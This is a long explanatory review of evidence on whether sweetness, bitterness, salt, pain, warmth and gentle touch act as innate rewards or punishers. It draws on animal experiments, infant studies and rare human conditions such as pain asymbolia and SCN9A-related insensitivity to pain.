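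In this deprivation experiment, the mice grew up without bitter, sweet or umami taste. Lacking sweet and umami taste gave them no way to learn that bitterness is bad. The test counted licks in the first moments of drinking, so illness after swallowing is an unlikely explanation. The mice could have tasted bitterness in their food during the three days, but ordinary food would have given them little reason to learn that it was bad. The evidence that bitterness is innately aversive to mice is therefore very strong. For sweetness, the best evidence against learning is the behaviour of human infants in the first hours after birth.

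### From the tongue to the amygdala

Taste signals pass through the brainstem and thalamus to the primary taste cortex, which lies in the insula. Peng, Gillis-Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Sweet and bitter taste in the brain of awake behaving animals*, bypassed the tongue by making neurons in the sweet or bitter area of this cortex sensitive to light, then stimulating them with light. *Sugars, Sweet Taste Receptors, and Brain Responses* (Lee and Owyang, 2017) describes two of the tests. In the first, mice could move between two chambers, and a laser stimulated their cortex in only one of them. Mice preferred that chamber if the light stimulated the sweet area and avoided it if the light stimulated the bitter area. In the second, stimulating the sweet area made mice lick more from a water bottle, while stimulating the bitter area made even thirsty mice lick much less.

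The chamber test is useful evidence of reinforcement, since the mouse's own movements turned the stimulation on and off and nothing touched its tongue. The stimulation also seems to have produced something like a taste. According to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), thirsty mice drinking plain water choked and pawed at their mouths when the laser stimulated the bitter area. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Scientists Turn Tastes On and Off* adds that mice trained to report tastes responded to stimulation as they did to real sweet and bitter liquids.

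The next stage, the amygdala, seems to contribute to whether a taste is good or bad, but it isn't necessary for recognising the taste. Fu, Minokoshi and Nakajima (2021), in *Recent Advances in Neural Circuits for Taste Perception in Hunger*, explain that the sweet cortex sends signals mainly to the basolateral part of the amygdala and the bitter cortex to its central part. Wang and colleagues (2018) found that stimulating the first connection made mice lick more water, while stimulating the second made them lick less. Mice with a silenced amygdala could still tell sweet from bitter but no longer behaved as if one were good and the other bad.

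Fu and colleagues also describe an experiment in which mice learned to respond to a cue for sucrose and to withhold the response to a cue for quinine. When researchers blocked signals from the taste cortex to part of the central amygdala, the mice failed to learn to withhold the response for quinine and were worse at responding for sucrose. Normal mice can therefore learn from the two tastes when to respond and when not to, as they would from a reward and a punisher.

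Peng and colleagues concluded that their results reveal the innate nature of attraction and aversion to tastes. The results are consistent with this conclusion, but they came from stimulating the brains of trained adults, and a circuit that had acquired its value through past meals might respond to the laser in the same way. The experiment with silent bitter cells is better evidence that the value is innate.

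Neuroscientists also dispute whether the cortex has separate areas for each taste. *The Insula and Taste Learning* (Yiannakas and Rosenblum, 2017) describes recordings from rats in which groups of neurons responded to all, some or none of the basic tastes. Another group recorded the activity of individual neurons in mice with a microscope and found no clear spatial arrangement by taste. Yiannakas and Rosenblum suggest that stimulating a supposed sweet or bitter area may also have activated neurons that represent pleasantness or control the internal organs.

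The basic reactions may not require the cortex. In one study, rats with extensive damage to the taste cortex responded normally to quinine and sucrose, although later work found that damage to 91% of it did affect behaviour. The anencephalic infants also reacted without a cortex. Value probably arises at several levels of the brain, with older structures producing immediate acceptance or rejection and the cortex and amygdala supporting learning and choice. An error in the cortical map would therefore barely weaken the case that sweetness and bitterness are innate reinforcers.

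### What sugar does after swallowing

Sugar can also reward an animal through its effects in the body. Sweet, umami and bitter taste cells need the ion channel TRPM5 to pass on their signals. Zhang, Hoon and colleagues (2003), in *Coding of sweet, bitter, and umami tastes*, found that mice without it cannot detect these tastes but can still detect sour and salty ones. Yiannakas and Rosenblum recount that such mice still come to prefer sucrose to water. They presumably learn that drinking from the sucrose bottle has better consequences.

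*Sweet Taste Is Complex* cites other studies in which mice without TRPM5 kept some response to sugar in their behaviour and taste nerves, so a faint remaining taste could have contributed to the preference. But if sugar's later effects account for the preference, sugar provides at least two primary reinforcers, its sweet taste and some consequence of digesting or absorbing it. The bottle that contains sugar would be a secondary reinforcer.

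The gut also detects sugar. Lee and Owyang explain that some hormone-releasing cells in the intestine carry the same T1R2 and T1R3 proteins as the sweet-sensing cells on the tongue. Sugar causes these intestinal cells to release GLP-1, a hormone that increases fullness and stimulates insulin. A separate protein that carries glucose out of the intestine also contributes to this response. The receptor that makes sugar taste sweet on the tongue therefore helps regulate hormones in the gut, which is further evidence that a receptor's effect depends on the cell that carries it.

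Sweet taste and sugar's later effects probably both have unlearned value, and in ordinary meals each strengthens the effect of the other. Animals might instead learn to like sweetness only because it predicts the later effects, which could explain much of what adult mice do. This explanation is less convincing for newborns, who prefer sugar solutions almost from birth, and who began to expect sugar in the experiment by Blass and colleagues after receiving tiny amounts. It also fits poorly with Rolls's observation that food placed directly in the stomach is only weakly rewarding.

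### Salt, sour and umami

A preference for salt appears after birth without obviously being learned. Liem (2017), in *Infants’ and Children’s Salt Taste Perception and Liking*, reports that newborns' facial expressions suggest indifference to salty water, though in one study mild salt solutions made newborns suck in less frequent bursts. By about four to six months, infants drink more salted than plain water and eat more salted than plain cereal. Liem thinks this change happens because the channels that detect sodium mature, and considers it unlearned because it does not require earlier experience of salty tastes. However, milk contains some sodium, so no infant reaches this age without any exposure.

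Experience with salty food may strengthen the preference, but most of the evidence is observational. In a rare controlled experiment, researchers fed infants a diet either low or high in sodium for five months, starting at three months old. At eight years old, the two groups did not differ in how much they liked or ate salt, but with only 27 children, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

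Experiments on rats provide stronger evidence that an innate rule relates the value of salt to the body's need for it. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge repeatedly showed rats a lever just before squirting an extremely salty solution into their mouths. The rats learned to turn away from the lever. The researchers then gave the rats drugs that made them sodium-deficient, a state they had never experienced. When the lever next appeared, the rats immediately approached and nibbled it, before they had tasted salt while deficient.

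The rats had learned that the lever predicted salt, but they could not have learned from experience that salt was good for a sodium-deficient body. Their brains must have combined a learned prediction of the taste with an unlearned value that depends on the body's state. The experiment does not show that people value salt in the same way, but Liem describes studies in which people liked salt more in later life if their mothers had suffered severe vomiting in pregnancy or if they had lost a lot of fluid themselves as infants. Early sodium loss may therefore have a lasting effect on human salt preference.

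Newborns dislike sour solutions by both measures. They purse their lips, and they drink less of a weak sugar solution when it contains citric acid. Yet Forestell and Mennella remark that everyone has seen a young infant grimace while eagerly sucking a lemon. Some older children come to prefer sour tastes, and this preference is related to how much fruit and other sour food they eat.

Infants' response to umami depends on what it is mixed with. Newborns relax and suck when they taste broth with added MSG, and infants drink more of this broth than of plain broth, but they reject MSG in plain water. Umami may work by making other flavours more pleasant. In *Experience-dependent changes in affective valence of taste in male mice*, Hamada, Mikami and colleagues (2023) found that mice raised on water drank no more umami solution than water in a 15-minute test, although they spent longer at the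 umami bottle. The evidence that umami is innately rewarding on its own is therefore weaker than the evidence for sweetness.

### How experience changes the value of a taste

An innate value can change with experience. Hamada and colleagues gave male mice only water (eight mice), an umami solution (nine) or bitter quinine (seven) to drink for three weeks after weaning. Mice raised on umami later preferred it to water, and mice raised on quinine became less averse to it. The aversion to quinine can still be innate, because mice avoid it the first time they drink it.

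Something similar seems to happen in infants. Some infants, usually because of an allergy or intolerance, drink formula with milk proteins broken into small pieces, which tastes much more bitter, sour and savoury than ordinary formula. Mennella and colleagues (2009) offered cereals with different tastes to infants aged four to nine months. While eating a bitter cereal, 38% of breastfed infants gaped, compared with 25% of infants fed ordinary cow's milk formula and none of those fed the broken-down formula.

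The infants who drank the broken-down formula also ate more of the bitter, sour and savoury cereals, but they ate more of the plain cereal too, so they may have been hungrier or more willing to eat cereal. The researchers did not assign infants to formulas at random, and infants with allergies may differ in other ways. The difference in gaping is harder to explain by hunger alone, though Fu and colleagues mention that rats reacted more positively to a mixture of sucrose and quinine after 48 hours without food.

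Infants may also eat more of a food before they appear to like it. In another experiment, infants ate green beans every day for eight days, and half of them had peaches afterwards. Both groups came to eat more beans, but only the infants who had peaches made fewer expressions of distaste. Repeated exposure may make a food acceptable, while pairing it with something sweet may give it a positive value. If so, the beans become a secondary reinforcer, partly because the peaches are sweet.

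Adults' liking for coffee and beer has a similar explanation. People who dislike the first sip may come to enjoy the drink because of its caffeine or alcohol, the sugar or milk in it, or the people they drink it with. They usually learn to like a particular drink rather than bitterness in general, so someone who loves black coffee will still spit out a bitter almond.

Learning also affects how much people enjoy sweetness. In *Learned Liking Versus Inborn Delight* (2010), the psychologist David Booth and colleagues distinguish the pleasure of sweetness itself from a learned liking for a familiar food or drink at its usual sweetness. A person who always takes one sugar in tea may find tea with three unpleasant, although a newborn would probably prefer the sweeter liquid. Adults' ratings of food are therefore weak evidence of which tastes are primary reinforcers, because people may be judging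 how closely a food matches what they have learned to expect.

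## Is pain an innate punisher?

Pain is the standard example of a punisher, but the word "pain" covers three things that usually happen together. When someone touches a hot pan, nerve endings in the skin detect heat that could damage tissue, which physiologists call nociception. The hand pulls back. The person finds the sensation bad and avoids touching the pan again. Pain is a punisher only because people find it bad and learn to avoid it. The withdrawal is a reflex, so a newborn who pulls a foot away from a needle does not necessarily find the sensation bad.

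### Feeling pain without minding it

People with pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, can tell that a stimulus is painful but do not seem to mind it. In 1928, Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a patient who could distinguish sharp objects from blunt ones all over her body. *Pain suffering and the self* quotes their account, in which she hardly reacted when they pricked, pinched or struck her, and never tried to avoid the investigator.

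In 1988, Berthier and colleagues described six more patients, all of whom had had strokes. They recognised painful stimuli as painful but did not withdraw from them, and showed either no emotion or an inappropriate one. They also seemed unable to learn to escape or protect themselves. If a person detects a stimulus but can't learn to avoid it, the stimulus is no longer a punisher for that person. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the number of reported cases of asymbolia at about 30.

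Neurologists disagree about the cause of pain asymbolia. Norman Geschwind suggested that damage to the insula disconnects the areas that register bodily sensation from those involved in emotion, including the amygdala. But the damage in Berthier's patients often extended beyond the insula, and according to *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (2015), nobody had replicated the result. The patient in that paper had extensive damage to the insula, anterior cingulate cortex and amygdala on both sides of the brain, yet still responded emotionally to pain. *Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience* proposes instead that patients feel detached from their pain, as if it were not happening to them.

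Berthier's patients also ignored threatening gestures, so their brain damage may have affected their response to danger in general. They had presumably disliked pain before their strokes. Asymbolia is therefore good evidence that pain can stop being bad while the sensation remains, but not evidence about how pain becomes bad.

### How newborns respond to a needle

Hospitals often prick newborns' heels to collect blood, so researchers can study infants' reactions to pain without causing any extra. *Clinical thresholds in pain-related facial activity* (Bucsea, Rupawala and colleagues, 2022) analysed recordings of 78 infants up to two weeks old, 37 born at full term and 41 born a few weeks early. A nurse held the lancet against the heel for 30 seconds before releasing the blade. Coders scored seven facial actions during the ten seconds before the cut and the ten seconds after. The table gives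 the percentage of infants who showed each action at least once after the cut.

| Facial action | Full-term infants | Preterm infants |
|---|---|---|
| Open lips | 73% | 65% |
| Bulging brow | 51% | 65% |
| Eyes squeezed shut | 51% | 72.5% |
| Deepened fold between nose and mouth | 47% | 60% |
| Mouth stretched sideways | 46% | 63% |
| Mouth stretched vertically | 24% | 27% |
| Taut tongue | 11% | 10% |

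Before the cut, 70.5% of the infants showed none of these actions, and most of the others only opened their lips, so the cut clearly affected their faces. But about half of the full-term infants did not bulge their brows or squeeze their eyes shut, and 21 of the 37 scored below the level that clinicians treat as significant pain. The overall strength of the brain's electrical response did not differ significantly between these infants and those who grimaced more, although its pattern did, so an infant with a calm face may still be processing the injury.

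A grimace is also weak evidence that the infant minds the cut. Bucsea and colleagues regard newborns' facial expressions as reflexes that begin in the brainstem, and the gape at quinine seems to be one too. The infants had also experienced pain before. On average, the full-term infants had been through about 12 procedures that broke the skin, and the preterm infants about 18.

In *fMRI reveals neural activity overlap between adult and infant pain*, Goksan, Hartley and colleagues (2015) scanned the brains of ten healthy newborns, aged one to six days, and ten adults while pressing a pinprick device against each person's foot with varying force. The infants visibly withdrew the leg at every level of force, while the adults never did. Of the 20 brain regions that responded in adults, 18 also responded in infants. These 18 included the anterior cingulate cortex, where activity in adults closely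 follows how unpleasant they find a pain.

The infants' brains also responded to gentler pricks. A force of 128 millinewtons activated 14% of the infants' brain volume but less than 1% of the adults'. Even 512 millinewtons activated only 9% of the adults' brain volume. Infants may be more sensitive to pain, or the same force may stimulate more nerve endings through their thinner skin.

The two regions that responded only in adults were the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex. These exceptions matter because both regions help evaluate a stimulus. Goksan and colleagues suggest that newborns may be too immature to evaluate the prick fully, and may not experience everything that adults find aversive about pain. But a study of only ten infants could easily miss a weak response in these regions.

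Imaging can't settle what the infants experienced. It supports an inference that infants probably feel something like what adults feel when they report pain, because their brain activity is similar. The inference is stronger the more closely the patterns match, but the same region can be active for different reasons, and infants can't report what they feel. Imaging also doesn't show whether an infant would learn to do something to prevent the prick. A sugar solution reduces newborns' pain scores without reducing their brains' response to the injury, so the two measures can conflict.

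Doctors don't need to be certain that infants feel pain to treat them for it. In the 1980s, they routinely operated on infants using muscle-paralysing drugs but without adequate pain relief. The imaging results make it much harder to defend the assumption that newborns respond to injury only by reflex.

### People who cannot feel pain

Some people are born unable to feel pain. In 2006, James Cox and colleagues traced the condition in several families to mutations in *SCN9A*, the gene for a sodium channel called Nav1.7. Nerve cells that detect tissue damage need this channel to pass on their signals. People who inherit two non-working copies of the gene never have a working channel, so they are the closest human equivalent of knockout mice. Other mutations in the gene make the channel overactive and cause attacks of severe pain, according to *Co‐Occurrence of SCN9A and PRRT2 Variants in a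 Patient*.

*Congenital Insensitivity to Pain: Novel SCN9A Missense and In-Frame Deletion Mutations* describes three Bedouin sisters, aged 15, 5 and 3. They could feel a light touch and a pinprick, but did not mind having their fingertips or Achilles tendons squeezed hard. They had burned themselves, broken bones and lost toes with little distress, and had bitten off the tips of their tongues. One girl's broken shoulder was discovered only because it swelled, and another's broken shin because she limped. A man in *Case Report: Mutant SCN9A Susceptible to Charcot Neuroarthropathy* could tell hot from cold but often burned his fingers on cigarettes without feeling pain.

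The mutations also leave many people with the condition unable to smell. The loss of pain is not always complete. *Functional confirmation that the R1488\* variant in SCN9A results in complete loss-of-function* describes a family in which one woman had felt no pain from burns, fractures, appendicitis or childbirth but had once had a headache, and her sister had felt some pain since adolescence.

These cases show that people need Nav1.7 to feel most kinds of pain. But people without the channel, like the mice without sweet receptors, mainly fail to detect a stimulus, so the mutation does not by itself show that the badness of pain is unlearned. Their injuries are better evidence that it is. If a child can break a bone or lose a toe with little distress, injury without pain does not seem to be much of a punisher. Infants would then be unlikely to learn to dislike pain because it predicts injury,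 since they would not much mind the injury itself.

*Case Report: Neuropathic pain in a patient with congenital insensitivity to pain* describes a 37-year-old woman who had no working Nav1.7 and had never felt acute pain. After childbirth, she developed symptoms typical of pain from nerve damage, and she came to describe them readily as pain. Her case closely resembles the experiment in which mice first tasted bitterness as adults. It suggests that a person can suffer pain without having learned from earlier pain that it is bad. But she is only one patient, and she had heard other people talk about pain all her life.

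### Rat pups that prefer a smell paired with shock

Regina Sullivan and colleagues found that rat pups up to about nine days old come to prefer an odour if they receive electric shocks in its presence. If pain were always a punisher, the odour should become unpleasant instead. *Developmental transitions in amygdala PKC isoforms and AMPA receptor expression* describes a typical procedure. In each of eight trials, a pup smells peppermint for 30 seconds and receives a mild shock to the tail in the last second. From about the tenth day, this kind of training makes pups avoid the odour.

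The change depends on which brain regions take part in the learning. In the first nine days, stimulation makes the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem nucleus, release large amounts of noradrenaline into the olfactory bulb, which processes smells. *Animal Models for Functional Gastrointestinal Disorders* explains that this helps pups learn their mother's odour. The amygdala becomes involved at about ten days, as levels of the stress hormone corticosterone rise. When researchers temporarily silenced the amygdala in these older pups, the pups no longer learned to avoid the odour, according to *Developmental Neurobiology of the Rat Attachment System and Its Modulation by Stress*.

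For several days after this change, the mother's presence can reverse the result. *Preverbal trauma as a history-dependent response architecture* describes an experiment in which pups trained alone learned to avoid the odour, while pups trained with their mother learned to prefer it. Her presence lowered their corticosterone, and when the researchers restored it, the pups learned to avoid the odour even with her there.

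The early preference has a plausible evolutionary explanation. A pup that can't yet walk will die without its mother, and she sometimes hurts her pups by stepping on them. A pup that learned to avoid her smell would be worse off than one that put up with the pain.

The experiment doesn't show that young pups like being shocked, because they received the shocks whatever they did and nobody tested whether they would work to get or prevent one. The shock may be unpleasant and still release the noradrenaline that makes the accompanying odour attractive. The results do refute the idea that pain, from birth, makes whatever comes before it bad. Pain acquires this effect later, though the effect may still be innate. Goksan and colleagues mention the rat pups when discussing why the amygdala did not respond in human newborns. But rats are born blind, deaf and much less mature than humans, so it is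 unclear whether human infants go through a similar period.

### Dogs reared in isolation

Ronald Melzack and T. H. Scott reported in 1957 that dogs reared in isolation did not avoid painful objects as dogs normally do. Melzack had begun this work in his doctoral thesis, *The Effects of Early Experience on the Emotional Responses to Pain* (1954). He raised two Scottish terriers alone from the age of four weeks to eight months, in cages with padded edges and a thick layer of paper on the floor. Four other terriers grew up in a home or in the laboratory. He then chased each dog with a toy car that gave a strong shock whenever it touched the dog.

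The normal dogs learned to avoid the car after two shocks on average. Clipper sat squealing through his first 12 shocks without trying to get away, and then ran about wildly, often straight back into the car. He reliably avoided it only after about 30 shocks. Sandy showed no emotion for the first 15 shocks and eventually took to sitting tensely in a corner with his back to the car. Both dogs also walked into burning matches, drew back a few inches and walked into them again, day after day. Melzack, Parchesky and colleagues later reported in *Neuropsychological Effects of Early Sensory Restriction* that seven of ten isolated terriers did not try to escape, apart from reflexes, when an experimenter touched their noses with a flaming match.

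Strong shocks greatly disturbed all of the terriers, and Clipper eventually avoided the car as precisely as a normal dog. He could hardly have learned this from the shocks if they had not been punishing, so the results above do not show that dogs have to learn that pain is bad.

The isolated dogs also had problems unrelated to pain. They were extremely excitable and sometimes spun in tight circles. Melzack, Hallett and colleagues found that recordings of a lion's roar deterred isolated dogs from pressing a window for food much less than they deterred normal dogs. The isolated dogs also kept pressing longer after the food stopped coming, and an isolated male ignored a female in heat. The researchers suggested that the dogs were so overwhelmed by their unfamiliar surroundings that they could not pick out what mattered. This would explain their behavior with the burning matches without assuming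 that they did not mind being burned. But most of these comparisons involved only two isolated dogs, and Fox and Stelzner (1966), in *Behavioural effects of differential early experience in the dog*, mention evidence that some breeds withstand isolation better than others.

Melzack's thesis also contains an experiment on rats, in which isolation had a different effect. Rats raised alone, with no earlier experience of shock, had to choose the lit one of two doors to reach food. When the correct door gave them a shock, they took about 7,300 seconds on average to complete the training, compared with about 610 seconds for isolated rats that received no shocks. Rats raised in groups took about 2,800 seconds when the correct door gave a shock. Isolation therefore made rats more sensitive to punishment, if anything. The isolated rats may have had minor knocks before, but they didn't need to learn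 about electric shocks to find them aversive.

### Learning to like chilli

Many people enjoy chilli even though it hurts. Capsaicin makes chillies hot by activating a receptor on pain-sensing nerve cells that also responds to painful heat, so the burn is a form of pain rather than a taste. Most people dislike the burn at first. Chilli lovers may have come to find it rewarding in itself, which would mean that experience can reverse the value of an innate punisher. Or they may put up with it because the flavour or the company outweighs the pain, as food did for the rats that crossed a shock to reach it.

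Other rewards that outweigh the burn can't fully explain why people eat chilli. The psychologist Paul Rozin found that many chilli eaters in Mexico and the United States like their food almost as hot as they can bear. Someone who adds chilli to a meal that already tastes good seems to be seeking the burn. Repeated exposure can dull the nerves' response to capsaicin, but a person who no longer felt the burn would have no reason to seek it. Rozin suggested that people enjoy the burn partly because they know it is harmless, much as they enjoy the fear of a roller coaster. His attempts to teach rats to prefer chilli mostly failed, so learning to like the burn may depend on knowledge or social experience that rats lack.

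The reversal is also narrow. People who love chilli do not usually come to enjoy burns or toothache, and they will still hurry to rinse out an eye they have rubbed with a chilli-covered finger. They have learned to like the burn of chilli in the mouth, but pain in general remains a punisher for them.

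## Are warmth and gentle touch innate rewards?

A newborn mammal that stays close to its mother gets food, protection and heat, so liking warmth and gentle touch has an obvious evolutionary advantage. But a mother usually holds her infant while she feeds it, which makes it hard to tell whether the liking is innate or the infant learns to like her touch because it predicts milk. In the 1950s, most psychologists thought that infants came to love their mothers in roughly this second way, which would make a mother's touch a secondary reinforcer, like the sight of a peach.

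### Harlow's cloth and wire mothers

The psychologist Harry Harlow tested this view on rhesus monkeys at the University of Wisconsin (Harlow, 1958, *The Nature of Love*). He separated infants from their mothers soon after birth and housed eight of them with two surrogate mothers each. One surrogate was a wooden block covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth, and the other was bare wire mesh. Four infants got their milk from the cloth surrogate and four from the wire one. If infants love whatever feeds them, the four fed by the wire surrogate should have grown attached to it.

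Harlow's *Love in Infant Monkeys* (1959) describes an experiment in which one group of infant monkeys fed from a wire surrogate mother and the other from a cloth one. Both groups spent far more time on the cloth surrogate throughout the 165 days of the experiment, and the infants that fed from the wire surrogate stayed on it no longer than feeding required. When a toy bear marched towards them beating a drum, infants from both groups fled to the cloth surrogate.

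Harlow raised four other monkeys without a surrogate for about eight months, then gave them both a cloth and a wire one. They screamed and kept their distance at first, but within ten days they were spending about nine hours a day on the cloth surrogate and less than an hour and a half on the wire one. Harlow reports that the first eight monkeys had spent about twice as long on the cloth, which implies around 18 hours a day.

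Learning from feeding can't easily explain these results. Infants that drank from the wire surrogate became less interested in it, although such learning should have made them value it more with every meal. Harlow also argued that stimuli associated with food lose their value fairly quickly when the food stops coming, whereas the monkeys' attachment lasted. Infants that were separated from their cloth surrogate at about five and a half months responded to it almost as strongly 18 months later.

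Infant monkeys cling by reflex, so the hours they spent on the cloth surrogate don't prove it was a reward. A better test used a dimly lit box with a window that the monkey could open briefly by pressing a lever. Four monkeys raised with both surrogates worked as hard to see the cloth surrogate as to see another infant monkey, but no harder to see the wire surrogate than an empty chamber. Monkeys raised without surrogates showed no preference for the cloth one. The sight of the cloth surrogate was therefore a secondary reinforcer. This sight probably got its value from how the surrogate felt, since milk made no difference to the result.

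However, the experiment does not show which feature of the surrogate was rewarding. The cloth was softer than the wire and also easier to cling to, and Harlow found that clinging and rocking each had some appeal of their own. The infants had also spent their first two weeks with a heating pad wrapped in a gauze diaper, so they might have learned to like soft cloth by associating it with warmth.

Harlow's accounts of the surrogates' temperature conflict. The 1958 paper describes both surrogates as heated, but the 1959 article describes the cloth one as unheated and reports that most infant monkeys left the heating pad for it as soon as they could climb. Heating the cloth surrogate did not seem to make it more attractive, but Harlow warned that his laboratory was always warm and that a colder room might give a different result. In later tests reported in *Nature of love* (Harlow and Suomi,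 1970), infants preferred a heated wire surrogate to a room-temperature cloth one in the first weeks of life, and only later came to prefer the cloth. Warmth may therefore be the stronger reward at first, but softness probably doesn't get all its value from warmth, since the older infants chose it over heat.

### Nerve fibres that respond to stroking

Human skin has nerve fibres, called C-tactile fibres, that respond especially well to a caress. They are common in hairy skin, have no insulating coat of myelin and conduct signals slowly. Most information about touch travels along faster, myelinated fibres, which help people tell what is touching them and where. *Tactile C fibers and their contributions to pleasant sensations* reports that some C-tactile fibres respond to a force of only 0.3 millinewtons, roughly the weight of a grain of rice. They respond equally well to a light touch from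 a sharp or a smooth probe, so they are little use for telling objects apart. Slow stroking with a fingertip or soft brush can make them fire at 50 to 100 impulses per second.

Line Löken and colleagues (2009) recorded from single C-tactile fibres in people's arms while a brush moved across the skin at different speeds. The fibres fired most at about 1 to 10 centimetres per second and less at slower or faster speeds, whereas the fast fibres fired more as the brush sped up. People's ratings of how pleasant the brush felt followed the same pattern as the C-tactile firing. *Feel-Good Requirements*, a review of touch for robots, notes that higher C-tactile firing rates go with higher ratings.

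People also act on this preference. In *Seeking pleasant touch* (Perini, Olausson and Morrison, 2015), volunteers chose after each stroke whether the next would be at the same speed or a different one, and they tended to repeat the intermediate speeds. This is closer to a test of reinforcement than a rating is, because their choices determined what they felt next.

C-tactile firing does not match pleasantness exactly, though. The palm has few C-tactile fibres, if any, yet *Touch perceptions across skin sites* found that people preferred intermediate speeds to very slow ones there too. Fast stroking, at 30 centimetres per second, was clearly less pleasant than stroking at 3 on the forehead, arm, shin and thigh, but not on the palm. Either other fibres contribute to the pleasure of stroking, as the 2026 review *Social stress and affiliative touch* suggests, or people learn from the rest of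 the body what a pleasant stroke feels like.

The effects of the two kinds of fibre can be studied separately in people with rare nerve disorders. Pawling, Cannon and colleagues (2017), in *C-tactile afferent stimulating touch carries a positive affective value*, mention patients who have lost their fast touch fibres but still have C-fibres. These patients describe slow stroking as a vague sensation, so C-tactile fibres alone don't seem to produce the rich experience of a caress.

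India Morrison and colleagues (2011) studied the opposite case, people with an inherited mutation that reduces the density of their C-fibres. These people could still feel the brush through their fast fibres, but they found slow stroking less pleasant than other people did, and their ratings did not follow the usual inverted U. This suggests that C-fibres contribute something specific to the value of touch. The finding is more informative than the loss of pain in people without Nav1.7, who mostly fail to detect the stimulus at all. But few people have the mutation, and it also affects the C-fibres that carry pain and temperature. The study also can't show whether the value is learned, because a person with fewer C-tactile fibres would have less to learn from.

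### What newborns learn from stroking

The strongest evidence from human infants comes from *Olfactory Classical Conditioning in Neonates* (Sullivan, Taborsky-Barba and colleagues, 1991). The researchers gave one-day-old infants ten 30-second exposures to a citrus smell while stroking them. Other infants received only the smell, only the stroking, or the stroking first and the smell afterwards. The next day, only the infants who had received both together turned their heads towards the smell.

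Control infants who received only the smell did not turn towards it, so familiarity alone was not enough to make it attractive. Those who were stroked before they smelled the citrus did not turn towards it either, so stroking had not simply made the infants more active. Stroking can therefore make a neutral smell attractive by the second day of life.

It is less certain that this makes stroking a reward. The learning was Pavlovian, meaning that the infants received the stroking whatever they did. *Good memories of bad events in infancy* (Sullivan, Landers and colleagues, 2000) reports that rat pups learned to prefer a smell paired with shocks, so a newborn may learn to approach a smell without having enjoyed what came with it. Newborn rats do not approach every smell they learn about, though. *Neural Correlates of Conditioned Odor Avoidance in Infant Rats* (Sullivan and Wilson, 1991) reports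 that pups can also learn to avoid one. Gentle stroking is a much more plausible reward than a shock, but the infants' head turns alone are not enough to prove that it is one.

A brief stroke is probably not a powerful reward either. When Blass and colleagues kept stroking infants' foreheads but stopped giving them sugar, the touch did not make up for the lost sugar.

A day-old infant has already been held and fed, so it could have begun to associate touch with milk. In animals, researchers can test for learning before the first meal. *The Experience of Being Born* describes how researchers simulated birth for rat fetuses near term. They brought the uterus outside the mother's abdomen and squeezed the fetuses inside it as labour would. They then took the pups out, stroked them with a soft brush in place of the mother's licking, and cooled and rewarmed them. Some were exposed to citral, a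 lemon-scented chemical, throughout the procedure, and these pups later used its smell to find and attach to a nipple.

The pups had never suckled, so the effect of the birth events did not come from an association with milk. The experiment can't show how much of it came from stroking, since the pups also experienced pressure and changes in temperature. Other studies have tested these stimuli separately. According to *Early development of olfactory circuit function*, ten minutes of exposure to a smell together with warmth, touch or milk is enough to make young rats prefer that smell, though these pups may already have been touched or fed.

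Touch inside the mouth also calms human newborns independently of sweetness. *A new look at some old mechanisms in human newborns* (1994) compared the effects of a pacifier and a sugar solution on crying, heart rate and movement. The pacifier calmed infants at once, but its effect ended soon after researchers removed it. Sugar calmed them more slowly but for longer. Sugar had no effect on infants whose mothers had taken methadone, an opioid, during pregnancy, but these infants responded normally to the pacifier. Touch and sweetness therefore seem to calm infants through different brain systems. However, the pacifier's effect may come partly from sucking, and calming an infant does not show that the touch is rewarding.

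Studies of older infants link their responses more closely to the speed of stroking. Merle Fairhurst and colleagues (2014) found that nine-month-olds' hearts slowed when a brush stroked their arms at 3 centimetres per second, but not at much slower or faster speeds. Jetro Tuulari and colleagues (2019) scanned infants a few weeks old and found that gentle stroking activated the posterior insula, which also responds to slow stroking in adults. *The Role of Affectionate Caregiver Touch in Early Neurodevelopment* describes an effect on learning. Four-month-olds stroked by a caregiver could later recognise a face that had been looking away from them, which infants of that age normally fail to do.

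These responses show that infants distinguish a caress from other kinds of touch. A slower heart rate can mean that an infant is paying attention rather than enjoying the touch, and the insula responds to many things besides pleasure. By nine months, an infant has also had many chances to learn that slow stroking comes from someone who feeds and comforts it.

### Switching on touch neurons in mice

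Sophia Vrontou and colleagues (2013) found that mouse neurons carrying a receptor called Mrgprb4 respond to stroking of hairy skin but not to pinching. They then made these neurons sensitive to an artificial drug, so that they could activate the neurons without touching the skin, and gave mice the drug in one of two chambers. The mice came to prefer that chamber, which suggests that activity in the neurons was rewarding.

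Elias, Succi and colleagues (2023), in *Touch neurons underlying dopaminergic pleasurable touch and sexual receptivity*, made the same family of neurons sensitive to light. They shone blue light on the backs of mice, and the mice later returned to the place where they had received it, even though no other mouse had been there. The light also made their brains release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward. According to the Zuckerman Institute's *Origins of Pleasurable Touch Traced from Skin to Brain in Mice*, the researchers traced a pathway from the skin through the spinal cord to the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain's reward system.

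The same light made the mice lower their backs into a posture female rodents adopt for mating, and removing the neurons greatly reduced sexual receptivity. These neurons may therefore matter more for sexual touch than for the comfort an infant gets from its mother. *The impact of C-tactile low-threshold mechanoreceptors on affective touch and social interactions* reports that activating another group of slow touch fibres, which resemble human C-tactile fibres, also makes mice prefer the place where the activation occurred.

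Later work has identified part of the chemical signal that makes touch pleasant. *Sensation of pleasant touch* (Hu and Hu, 2022) discusses experiments by Liu and colleagues on PROK2, a small protein that touch neurons release in the spinal cord, and its receptor, PROKR2. Normal mice came to prefer a chamber where an experimenter had stroked them. Mice without PROK2 in their sensory neurons did not, although they still reacted normally to pain and itch. This is close to the ideal knockout, an animal that loses one reward but keeps its other responses, though the mice were not shown to detect the stroking as well as normal mice do.

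None of these results rules out learning. A laboratory mouse spends its first weeks being licked by its mother and sleeping in a heap with its siblings, so activity in its touch neurons has often accompanied milk and warmth. Mueller and colleagues dealt with this problem for bitterness by keeping the taste cells silent until adulthood. The equivalent experiment for touch would keep a mouse's touch neurons silent from birth, then test whether activating them for the first time is rewarding.

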